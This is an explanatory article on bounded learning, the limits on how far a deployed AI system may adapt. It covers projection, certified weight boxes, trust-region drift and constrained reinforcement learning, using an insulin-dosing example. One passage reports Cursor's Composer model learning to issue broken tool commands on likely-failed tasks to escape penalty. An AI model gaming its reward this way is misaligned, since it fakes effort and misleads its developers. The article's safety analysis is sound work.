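# Bounded learning: limits on how far a deployed AI system can adapt

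## Learning after deployment and the places where a limit can be set

In bounded learning, an AI system keeps learning after deployment, but only within limits its designers set beforehand. This lies between freezing a model and allowing unrestricted online learning. A frozen model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same for as long as it is in use. Unrestricted online learning changes the parameters in response to whatever data arrive, without limits set in advance.

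Freezing is the usual practice. According to *SoftModel* (2026), developers almost always train a neural model and then hold its weights constant in service. This has a plain advantage, which is that people can test the exact object they are going to use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list what it costs to give that up: training infrastructure, the risk that new learning destroys old abilities ("catastrophic forgetting"), and a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks for every update. (The three work for a company whose memory product is an alternative to such updates.)

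The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the situations a system encounters drift away from the ones it learned from, a problem called distribution shift. Royston, Ware and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, analysed four years of data from 48 young people with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes, a disease that destroys the body's insulin production. Their mean insulin use rose from 27.2 units a day in the first three months to 65.7 units at the end. A dosing rule fitted just after diagnosis and then frozen would have been badly wrong within a year or so. Needs also differ between users and vary over time for the same user. According to *Coming of age*, a paper on automated insulin delivery, one person's need can range from a third to three times the planned amount, even without illness.

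*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on older ones still in production. Continual-learning methods, which are designed for this, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to baselines that included fine-tuning and ordinary online learning, so how a model updates matters as well as whether it does. Machines also wear out, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) lists ageing among the reasons engineers never fully know the equations of the system they are trying to control.

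A model that learns from live use can go wrong in ways that a frozen model cannot. The developers of the programming tool Cursor release a new version of their coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, after training it on users' responses and running a test suite. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for those failures. The developers found and corrected the fault, but a limit set in advance is meant to contain such faults before anyone finds them.

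### An insulin controller that learns

Consider a controller that doses insulin at meals. The patient wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and enters the size of each meal. The controller has a single parameter, θ, its estimate of how many units of insulin this patient needs for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. A doctor sets θ to 1.0 at the start. (The numbers are invented and the physiology is much simplified.)

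The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. Here the policy is dose = θ × c, where c is the number of 10-gram portions in the meal. When θ is 1, a 60-gram meal gets 6 units. Some hours later the controller compares the patient's glucose with a target of 120 mg/dl and makes an update, raising θ by 0.002 for every mg/dl above the target or lowering it by the same amount for every mg/dl below. If the reading is 150, θ goes up by 0.06 and the next 60-gram meal gets 6.36 units.

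Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A controller that always gives the insulin dose its current estimate implies will have trouble distinguishing a dose that was too small from a meal that was larger than the patient said. Small deliberate variations in the dose help to distinguish the two. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, learns from varied actions on a very large scale. In the paper's simplified version, a suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0, so the policy that maximises reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Exploration needs a limit of its own because an experimental dose of insulin can put someone in hospital, whereas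 an unwanted code suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment.

### Four places for a limit

The most direct limit is on the range of the estimate. Suppose the designers require θ to stay between 0.7 and 1.3. If an update would take it to 1.36, the software sets it to 1.3 instead. This is projection, which moves a proposed value outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Projection is trivial with one parameter but can take substantial computation with millions. A penalty on large changes is a weaker limit. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SafeAdapt* that a penalty only discourages parameters from moving, so a strong enough reward can override it, whereas projection after every step keeps them within the allowed set however strong the reward is.

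Designers can also restrict the doses that the controller may try. A crude limit allows only doses within 5% of the one that θ implies. A more ambitious limit uses a statistical model of the patient and permits a dose only if glucose will very probably stay above 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose). *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes one such method, which found the best dose for simulated patients without prior knowledge. The method is safe only with high probability, and five mild episodes of hypoglycaemia occurred in the simulations.

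A third option is to cap how far the estimate may move in a day. A cap of 0.05 reduces the update of 0.06 above to 0.05, so one day of faulty sensor readings can do little damage. A fault that lasts six days can still move θ from 1.0 to 1.3, but the cap gives somebody time to notice it.

Finally, separate code can enforce a maximum dose, say 10 units, whatever the learner outputs. This safety layer works even if θ has become nonsense, and learning cannot alter it. But a cap on single doses doesn't limit their total, so three doses of 8 units within an hour would all pass. For this reason, *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) works with a layer that limits the total insulin still active in the body. The simulated test environment in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines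 a maximum dose for each patient with a 60-minute gap between doses. Real pumps also have maximum settings.

Anisimov and colleagues also worry that layers of this kind can hide a learner's loss of safe behaviour without preventing it. The insulin example supports this. If θ drifts up to 1.3, the cap trims the dose for a 90-gram dinner from 11.7 units to 10, and the evening may pass without incident. But the 60-gram lunch gets 7.8 units instead of 6, and the cap doesn't reduce that dose because it is under 10.

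Working designs tend to mix these limits. *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* (Shi, Dassau and Doyle, 2018) describes a method that adapts a patient's carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers (so a lower ratio means larger doses). The ratio may change by at most 30% from one weekly round to the next. Average glucose after meals may change by at most 12 mg/dl. The ratio also may not fall below the highest value that has already led to a risk of hypoglycaemia. The designers fixed the rule for this last limit in advance, but its value comes from experience, and it tightens only after a ratio has led to such a risk.

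### Limits on behaviour and limits on parameters

A safety envelope is the set of states, actions or parameter values that people judge acceptable before the system starts to adapt. *Safe AI* (2022) defines it as the part of the operating context known to be safe. This excludes the part known to be unsafe and any parts, safe or unsafe, that nobody has yet identified.

An envelope can limit behaviour or parameters, and the two are easy to confuse. "Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl" limits behaviour. This is what matters to the patient, but software can't guarantee it, because glucose also depends on food, exercise and illness. "θ stays between 0.7 and 1.3" limits a parameter. Software can guarantee that with one comparison, but θ itself doesn't matter to the patient. The parameter envelope is therefore useful only if staying inside it keeps behaviour acceptable, and someone has to show that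 it does.

In the insulin example a few lines of algebra are enough. Let each 10-gram portion raise glucose by r, and let each unit of insulin lower it by s. Then

glucose after the meal = glucose before + c × (r − s × θ).

Suppose glucose starts at 120 mg/dl, with a 60-gram meal (c = 6) and r = 40. Glucose after the meal falls as θ rises, so the worst case in the allowed range is θ = 1.3. In that case, glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dl only if s is at most about 37. Every allowed value of θ is therefore safe for this meal if the patient's glucose drops by 35 per unit, but if it drops by 40 per unit, θ = 1.3 brings glucose down to 48, which is severe hypoglycaemia, even though θ is still within the allowed range.

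Lowering the ceiling to 1.2 fixes the problem at s = 40. But *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) notes that insulin sensitivity varies within a single day as well as between patients. If s can reach 45, the ceiling must fall to about 1.07, yet on days when s is 35, bringing glucose back to exactly 120 requires θ = 1.14. The range that is safe every day therefore excludes the best estimate on some days. The effect here is small, with glucose at about 135 instead of 120. It would be much larger for patients like those of Royston and colleagues, whose mean insulin use doubled in about a year. A fixed ceiling slightly above the starting value would soon have left them with too little insulin.

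For neural networks, nobody can do this algebra by hand, but the requirement is the same. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a connected region T of parameter space that contains the current parameters and in which every θ′ has an expected penalty score φ of at most δ. The score measures bad behaviour (in their experiments, the error rate on an earlier task), and δ is the highest acceptable average. Any update that stays in T meets the specification, whatever data or algorithm produced it. The expectation is taken over the earlier task's data distribution, so the guarantee holds on average and for inputs of that kind.

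Without such a link, a model can stop working properly even while its parameters stay within their limits. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confines a language model's weights to bounds so tight that rounding them returns the originally released file. Liu and colleagues projected an update that had already diverged in training into these bounds. Every weight was then within its limit, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with the tens or below for working models in the same study. They therefore do not claim that the released model's safety test results apply to an updated one.

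A system's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues froze a language model's weights and gave it an external memory of lessons from earlier tasks. On a customer-service test in banking, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections. A limit on changes to the weights would not have detected this learning. Such a system needs limits on what enters its memory or on what it does.

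A limit on behaviour can restrict an outcome that matters, but it can be hard to predict whether a change to the system will stay within that limit. Shi and colleagues, for example, allow average glucose, which matters to patients, to change by at most 12 mg/dl. The function that links the carbohydrate ratio to glucose is unknown, so their algorithm estimates it from past weeks with a straight-line approximation, and the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

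### Where the idea comes from

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, loads and attitudes within which it can fly safely. In the 1980s the Airbus A320 became the first airliner with full envelope protection in its flight-control software, which disregards the part of a pilot's command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope. Boeing's 777 lets the crew override the limits by pushing harder on the controls. The two makers disagreed about whether the pilot or the software should have final authority, and anyone who designs a safety layer has to make the same choice.

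Learning controllers also began with aircraft. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the definition of an adaptive control system to Drenick and Shahbender, who in 1957 described one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Engineers wanted such systems because an autopilot with constant settings might work only in a small part of the flight envelope. An early method, the "MIT rule" of 1958, changes a parameter θ at the rate

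dθ/dt = −k × e × ∇e,

where e is the gap between actual and desired output, ∇e is the gradient of that gap with respect to θ, and k sets the speed of learning. The insulin controller's update is a version of this rule with discrete steps. Engineers soon found that the MIT rule could make a system unstable, especially when there was a long enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Insulin takes hours to act, so a controller that kept updating before the last dose had taken effect would be open to the same trouble. Exploration has a precursor in the same period, in Feldbaum's "dual control" of 1960. Feldbaum argued that a good control action must both probe the system, to learn about it, and be cautious enough to keep it stable, and that too much of either spoils the other.

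*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) applies these concerns to machine learning that runs too fast for humans to supervise. It starts from two existing methods. The first, a provable envelope, lets a self-driving car follow any policy it has learned, as long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physics allows. If all cars follow such rules, one can prove that they never collide, but the proof requires full knowledge of the dynamics. The second, a circuit breaker in a financial market, limits how far prices may move. It doesn't require that knowledge, but it gives correspondingly little assurance.

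Manheim's middle course is an envelope whose limits depend on context. Automated monitors, possibly with human help, watch for changes in conditions and set the limits, which people can then revise at human speed. His example is software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An attacker could feed it messages crafted to make it ban innocent users. A monitor that detects a sudden change in the data could halt the system, or keep the suspect data out of training until someone has reviewed it. A regulator or an industry body could run the envelope separately from the company that runs the learner. Manheim called the idea "essentially a stop-gap measure". It also stretches the notion of a limit fixed beforehand, because only the procedure for setting limits stays fixed.

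### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. The inequality for s above is a small proof that holds for a patient whose glucose responds linearly, but no real patient's glucose does. Most of the doubt about any proof of bounded learning is therefore about whether its assumptions hold where the system is used.

Simulations can test conditions that would be unethical or very slow to study in real patients. Shi and colleagues ran their method on 111 simulated adults for 24 weeks. In one scenario they doubled the patients' background insulin at the start, and the median patient's time with blood glucose below 70 mg/dl fell from 15.7% in the first week to zero in the last. The researchers included random illness, skipped meals and sensor noise, but assumed that patients announced every meal they ate. The result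 is good evidence about how the method handles the disturbances they programmed, but weak evidence about others, such as unannounced meals.

Field records include disturbances that nobody thought to program into a simulation, but they usually lack a comparison that would isolate the effect of a limit. Although the dosing algorithm in the study by Royston and colleagues kept adapting for four years, the share of the day patients spent in the target glucose range fell from 82.2% to 65.3% over that time. The researchers suggest that missed mealtime doses may have contributed to changes in insulin use, but the data are not enough to determine how much of the decline was due to the algorithm, the patients or the disease. The analysis also excluded days on which the system was active less than half the time.

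Regulatory documents show what an authority accepts as sufficient and what a manufacturer must document. For example, a predetermined change control plan lists the later changes to a medical device that need no new approval. These documents are poor evidence of how those changes affect patients. Conceptual arguments can show that a design is coherent, or that it rests on a premise nobody has defended, but not how often it will fail. When Manheim made his proposal, he knew of no existing system of the kind, so he could argue for building one but had no failure rates to report.

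## Proofs about limits on parameters and updates

Proofs that a limit on parameters keeps behaviour acceptable depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Control engineers encountered most of these assumptions decades before anyone tried to certify a neural network.

### Projection in adaptive control

The insulin controller cuts θ off sharply at 0.7 and 1.3. Control engineers often prefer a gradual version, because their proofs treat learning as continuous motion. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, define it with two convex sets, one inside the other. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) A convex function f equals 0 on the edge of the inner set and 1 on the edge of the outer set. Let y be the change that the learning rule proposes. If θ is in the inner set, or if y points inwards, the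 change goes ahead in full. Otherwise the operator removes part of it:

dθ/dt = y − f(θ) × (the outward part of y).

Where f is 0.25, a quarter of the outward part of the update disappears. At the outer edge all of it disappears, and θ can only move along the edge or back inward, so an estimate that starts in the outer set never leaves it.

The bound holds whatever the sensors report and however the controlled system behaves. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) describes it as "independent of the system dynamics". For the same reason, the bound alone implies nothing about the system.

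To prove something about the system, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that resembles stored energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, show how the method works in model-reference adaptive control. The designer writes down a reference model, which is a simulated system that responds as the real one should. The controller then adjusts its gains (the multipliers it applies to measured signals) until the real system follows the simulated one. Leaving out some weighting factors, the Lyapunov function is

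U = (tracking error)² + (distance of the gains from the ideal gains)².

The designer picks an update rule that makes U fall whenever there is a tracking error. The ideal gains cancel out of the rule, so the designer doesn't need to know them, but they must exist. This means that some constant setting of the controller would make the real system behave exactly like the reference model, which control engineers call the matching assumption. In the insulin example, some constant θ would have to give the right dose at every meal. The assumption fails for a patient whose insulin sensitivity changes during the day.

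The calculation is also simplest in continuous time. Software learns in discrete steps, which add further terms. Vernade and colleagues note that rigorous proofs then typically need small steps, normalised updates, projection or something similar.

The argument covers projection only if the ideal gains lie within the allowed range. Then, as Lavretsky and colleagues prove, removing the outward part of an update never increases the second term of U, because the ideal point is always on the inward side of the edge. If the ideal point is outside the range, projection may remove the change that the system needs. This can happen to the insulin controller with a ceiling of 1.07 on any day when the patient needs 1.14.

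Annaswamy and Fradkov call it an idealisation to assume that only the parameters are unknown. By the early 1980s, engineers had realised that update rules with stability proofs could fail when there were outside disturbances or when the model omitted some of the system's dynamics. The models are also usually linear approximations. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), they may hold only near one operating point, in which case the guarantees are no longer global.

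Hussain and colleagues use projection to keep a feedback gain between −θmax and θmax in a system with one unknown constant, a. The designer's model omits something between the controller and the system, such as a slow actuator. Their conditions imply that θmax must be large enough to include the ideal gain, but small enough that the most extreme gain doesn't make the combined system and actuator unstable.

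For example, suppose that a lies between −1 and 1 and that the reference model settles at rate 1. With a fast actuator (natural frequency 10, damping ratio 1), θmax must at least be above 2 and below 16.2. With a slow one (natural frequency 2, damping ratio 0.5), it would have to be above 2 and below 1.5, so no range qualifies. To choose a range that provably works, a designer needs to know something about the part of the system missing from the model.

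According to Vernade and colleagues, projection may leave a lasting error even when everything stays bounded, and the size of that error depends on unknown quantities. A parameter also doesn't have to settle on its true value. Many adaptive controllers provably track their target without ever collecting enough information to identify the system. An inspector who finds θ well inside its range therefore can't conclude that the controller has learned the patient's needs.

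### A box around two weights

For a given input, one can calculate how far a neural network's weights can move before the output becomes unacceptable, even though the network has no equations of motion to analyse. For example, a classifier might accept a case when its score is at least zero. With weights (1, −0.5) and input (2, 1), the score is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If each weight may move by up to r, the score is lowest when both weights fall by r, which reduces it by 2r + r = 3r. The lowest possible score is therefore 1.5 − 3r, which is non-negative as long as r is at most 0.5. At r = 0.5, the allowed box runs from 0.5 to 1.5 for the first weight and from −1 to 0 for the second.

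Suppose that training on new data produces the weights (0.3, −0.7), which would lower the score to −0.1. Projection raises the first weight to its floor of 0.5 and leaves the second, which is within its limits, at −0.7. The score is then 0.3, so the classifier still accepts the case. The limits guarantee this without any retesting or knowledge of the new data.

The box excludes many harmless settings. The weights (0.3, 0.2) give a score of 0.8 but lie outside it. Boxes of other shapes are also possible. If the first weight may move by up to a and the second by up to b, the requirement is 2a + b ≤ 1.5, and the box with the largest area has a = 0.375 and b = 0.75. If only the first weight needs to change, freezing the second allows a to be as large as 0.75. The best box therefore depends on which weights future learning will need to change, which the designer may not know.

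### Certified boxes for neural networks

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method called InterContiNet on this idea. Each task gets a box of weights inside the previous task's box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues later separated the problem of finding the box from the training method. They call the safe region T, in which the expected penalty φ on the original task never exceeds δ, a locally invariant domain. The current weights alone form such a domain if they meet the requirement, but that leaves no room to learn. The aim is therefore to find the largest such domain. This is intractable for arbitrary shapes, so in practice they search among boxes.

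Nobody can check every point in a box with thousands of dimensions, so interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper bound. In the example above, the score lies between 0 and 3 for all weights in the box. If the next layer multiplies it by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, the result lies between 0 and 3.6. Most common activation functions never fall as their input rises, so the software can apply them to each bound separately. At the last layer, if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, every setting of the weights in the box classifies that case correctly. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

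The bounds are always valid but often loose, because interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same number as if they varied independently. Suppose a hidden value between 1 and 3 feeds two units that copy it, and the output is the difference between the copies. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer.

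To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues alternate between enlarging the box and raising a penalty if the bound on φ exceeds δ. Gradient-based search can't use accuracy, which changes in jumps, so they search with a smooth substitute, the probability that the model gives to the correct class. They then check the finished box against real accuracy.

In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task appeared early. Later growth was mostly in weights that hardly affected the output. The method therefore saves several boxes as the box grows and projects each update onto either the nearest one or the one that gives the best result on the current data.

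When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box and the weights must stay in all of them. Suppose a second task in the small example allows 0.2 to 0.8 for the first weight and −0.9 to −0.5 for the second. The overlap with the first box is 0.5 to 0.8 and −0.9 to −0.5. The overlap can't be empty, because the current weights lie in both boxes, but it can't grow as tasks accumulate and may shrink. If the model can't meet the requirement on a new task while staying inside the old boxes, there is no box for that task.

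### How much a sample can prove

Interval bounds certify particular cases, while the definition concerns an average over all the cases that the original task could produce. Hoeffding's inequality bridges the gap. For N independent cases and a score between 0 and 1, the true average is worse than the sample average by more than

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

with probability at most β. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.039, or about 3.9 percentage points. If interval bounds certify 930 of the 1,000 cases, the model will be right at least 89.1% of the time on cases of that kind. One calculation covers every setting of the weights in the box, because a certified case is correct for all of them. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

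The inequality assumes that the cases had no influence on the choice of box. A search that enlarges the box until exactly 93% of the cases pass will stretch it in directions where these cases happen to have slack, though other cases may have none. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention the extreme example of a box based on a single test point, which could be very large but guarantee almost nothing. A sound procedure needs one set of cases for training and finding the box, and a fresh set to certify it.

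Saving several boxes requires a slightly larger margin. If the software may later choose among ten, all ten certificates have to hold at once, and dividing β by ten to account for this raises the margin from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

The text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* describes an evaluation set kept out of training, but its pseudocode uses the same data for training and for the search for the box. If the experiments followed the pseudocode and the final check used no fresh cases, the certificates are valid for the sample, but the 3.9-point margin doesn't extend them to new cases. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the training set.

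### Results for image and text classifiers

Both groups tested their methods on sequences of small tasks, such as telling apart the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In the task-incremental format, which is the easiest, the network is told which task each test case comes from. In the domain-incremental format it isn't told, but the question is the same for every task, such as whether a digit is odd or even. In the class-incremental format, the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen so far, again without being told the task.

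The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that Wołczyk and colleagues report after the last of five tasks. "Best rival" is the best method they compared that gives no guarantee and stores no old data.

| Test | InterContiNet | Best rival | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Split-MNIST), task-incremental | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Digits, domain-incremental | 77.8 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
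| Digits, class-incremental | 40.7 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
| Photographs (Split-CIFAR-10), task-incremental | 72.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Photographs, domain-incremental | 69.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| Photographs, class-incremental | 19.1 | 17.4 | 82.7 |

The guarantee did not lower scores on the easiest digit test, but it lowered them by about 20 points on the easiest photograph test. Every method did badly in the class-incremental format, so a network that stays within its limits may still fail to learn what people want it to.

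The guaranteed floor can also be far below actual performance, so a low floor doesn't mean that the model has forgotten anything. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network had 95.3% accuracy after the first task, and the designers required it to keep at least 95% of that, which gave a floor of about 90.5%. When they required only 5%, the floor guaranteed almost nothing, but measured accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90%.

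Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for starting with a large box and shrinking it until it passes, which yields a valid box but not necessarily a large one. They also found it numerically unstable and note that its published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. On a two-task digit test, their own method took about 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

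The main digit experiment used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and results were averaged over 100 runs. All methods retained the earlier tasks in the task-incremental format. In the other two formats, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the boxes did about as well as methods without guarantees. In the domain-incremental format, the boxes preserved the first task better than those methods did. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse.

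For photographs, they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task and then updated only its last part. The main text describes this part as the final linear layer, while the appendix describes it as a small network on top of ResNet18. In the domain-incremental format, their method was consistently more accurate than the other methods, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others achieved in practice. Class-incremental learning remained very hard for every method, but the boxes protected the first task much better than the other methods did.

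The language tests used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a large language model produces to represent a text. For each of five frozen language models, the researchers trained one linear layer to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and certified a box for that layer. They then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech collections. Accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than the baseline and sometimes as good or better, while the certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would keep a substantial part of its accuracy on Jigsaw. But the baseline came from only one of the five language models, so a better result with another model may reflect better embeddings rather than a harmless limit.

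In a similar test, they updated a classifier of English sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) on texts in other languages. For three of the language models, the results were about as good as those of a baseline that only penalises changes to important weights, and occasionally better. The certificates were again well above zero.

The largest improvement came from using data from a future task. In a class-incremental digit test with two tasks, an ordinary box allowed an average accuracy of only 0.20 on the second task. The researchers then used a little data from that task to identify the weights it would need and froze the other 82.5%, which raised accuracy to 0.73. As with freezing the second weight in the small example, weights that can't move use up none of the room for error, so the others can move further.

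The gain was sensitive to the share of frozen weights. Accuracy was below 0.4 with half or 90% of the weights frozen, and below 0.1 with 95% frozen. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 even at the best setting. Without data from the second task, the best average was 0.39. Such data can be collected beforehand only if the change is foreseen, as when a hospital plans to extend a model to a known group of patients.

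None of these experiments certifies a large network as a whole. Interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and small changes in the early layers affect the bounds most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in deep enough networks, the early layers will be practically frozen and only the last ones will be able to learn. In the photograph and language tests, they restricted learning to the last part of the network from the start. Researchers still have to test by experiment whether small changes throughout a language model preserve its behaviour.

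### A box for policies

Anisimov and colleagues applied the same kind of box to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards. They start with a list of every situation in which some action is dangerous, along with the safe actions in each. If a situation has M safe actions, their certificate requires the policy to give those actions a combined probability above M/(M + 1). For example, if two safe actions have a combined probability above 2/3, at least one has more than 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. Because the list covers every dangerous situation, the guarantee needs no sampling margin.

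They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. After learning one layout, the agent adapted to a second. After ordinary retraining, an average of 10% of its journeys through the first layout were safe over ten runs. With a penalty on changing important weights, 60% were safe, and with the box, all were safe. All three versions mastered the second layout.

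In another grid, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the box again preserved safety, but the agent's reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The certificate covered avoiding poisoned apples but not collecting good ones.

The theorem requires a finite number of situations and a complete list of the dangers. It guarantees that the agent stays safe on the first layout, but not that it avoids holes that appear only in the second. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that tries less probable actions while learning can still fall into a hole, unless something limits its exploration.

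### Limits on the size of an update

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often limit how far a policy may change in one update. The learner uses data from its current policy to estimate how well a changed policy would do, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the two policies grow apart. This reason for the limit originally had little to do with safety. A trust region is the neighbourhood of the current policy in which the learner relies on the estimate. The learner moves to the best policy it can find there, collects new data, and sets a new trust region around that policy.

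Trust-region methods usually measure distance by behaviour, since equal changes in two weights can have very unequal effects. The common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new policy's distribution over actions in some situation and Q is the reference policy's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and grows as P puts probability on actions that Q rarely takes.

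A small divergence can still allow a large change in the probability of a rare event. If the reference policy chooses a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, a divergence limit of 0.02 allows that rate to rise to about once in 80, because such an improbable action contributes little to the sum that defines the divergence.

Small steps also add up. Let the policy choose a dose from a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ never changes. The divergence between two such policies is

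(difference between the means)² / 2σ².

A divergence limit of 0.01 per update allows the mean to move by about 0.14σ each time. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by about 14σ and the divergence from the original policy is 100. The individual divergences add up to only 1, but divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 100 equal steps give 100² × 0.01 = 100. If each step went up or down at random, the expected divergence from the original policy would be 1.

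In the insulin example, suppose the dose for a 60-gram lunch averages 6 units with a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit then allows each daily update to raise the average by 0.07 units, which is too little for anyone to notice. After 100 days of such increases, the average is about 13 units, even though every update stayed within the limit. A sensor that always reads slightly too high would produce this pattern, and so would an attacker who feeds the learner misleading data.

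A step limit does give people time to catch drift. If someone compares the policy with an approved version after every ten updates, the divergence since the last check can't exceed 10² × 0.01 = 1 in this example, or a shift of 1.4σ. But this protects the patient only if the check happens and someone acts on the result.

### Fixed and moving reference points

The drift is possible because each update is measured against the latest policy. If the designers measure every update against the original policy instead, the number of updates no longer matters. A limit of 0.5 on the divergence from the original keeps the mean within one standard deviation of its starting value, or between 5.5 and 6.5 units for the 60-gram lunch. The box around the two weights is also this type of limit, because its centre doesn't move when the weights do.

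As with a fixed ceiling on θ, the disadvantage is that a patient's needs can outgrow the limit. Doctors could then approve a new reference, but repeated approvals can cause the same drift as repeated updates, only more slowly.

A fixed reference also doesn't prevent small differences from accumulating over many decisions. SPoRt, a method that Anisimov and colleagues discuss, limits the ratio between the probability a new policy gives to an action and the probability a base policy gives to it. If the ratio can be at most 1.1 at each decision, any particular sequence of 50 decisions can become up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A failure that happened in one run out of 1,000 could then happen in almost 12% of runs. At 100 decisions the formula allows any failure rate, so Anisimov and colleagues describe the method's bound as vacuous for long tasks.

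A third option is to let the reference move but keep the requirement fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this in a version of their method that stores cases from earlier tasks. When the model can't learn a new task well enough inside its box, the software computes a new box around the current weights, which must meet the original requirement on the stored cases. The weights can move a long way over time, but only through regions where that requirement still holds. With 15,000 stored cases, this version did better on the class-incremental digit test than A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old data.

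The method works only if someone is allowed to keep the old data and that data still represents what the system will face. The software drew 200 stored cases per task for each new box. Even if those cases had played no part in choosing the box, a sample that size would leave a margin of 8.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the margin grows if the guarantee has to hold across many recalculations.

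## Proofs about limits on exploration

The certificate for the Frozen Lake agent doesn't protect it while it explores, and exploration is dangerous wherever a single trial can do damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some of the movements it tries could damage the plant or hurt people nearby. The insulin controller's experimental doses carry the same kind of risk.

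Testing beforehand helps less here than with limits on parameters, because often the only way to learn that a trial is harmful is to run it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown system. Every method below therefore starts from something already known to be acceptable, such as a safe dose, and adds an assumption about how far that knowledge extends. Some methods limit the average rate of accidents, others limit each single trial, and others limit the total loss.

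### An average limit on accidents

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state and the policy π chooses an action, and together these determine how likely each next state and reward are. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π). A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, for example 1 for each crash, and a limit d on its expected total, J_C(π):

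maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 crashes per episode, where an episode is one complete run of the task. Over 10,000 episodes, a policy that just meets the limit will crash about 100 times without violating it. If the episodes are independent, the policy's chance of never crashing is practically zero.

The limit also allows all the crashes to happen in the same kind of situation. If a patient exercises hard on one day in 100, a dosing policy could cause severe hypoglycaemia on every such day and still meet a limit of 0.01 per day. Discounting loosens the limit further. Achiam and colleagues define both totals with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which multiplies whatever happens at step t by γ^t. If γ is 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as about 0.05 of a crash, so a limit of 0.01 allows a crash at that step in about a fifth of episodes.

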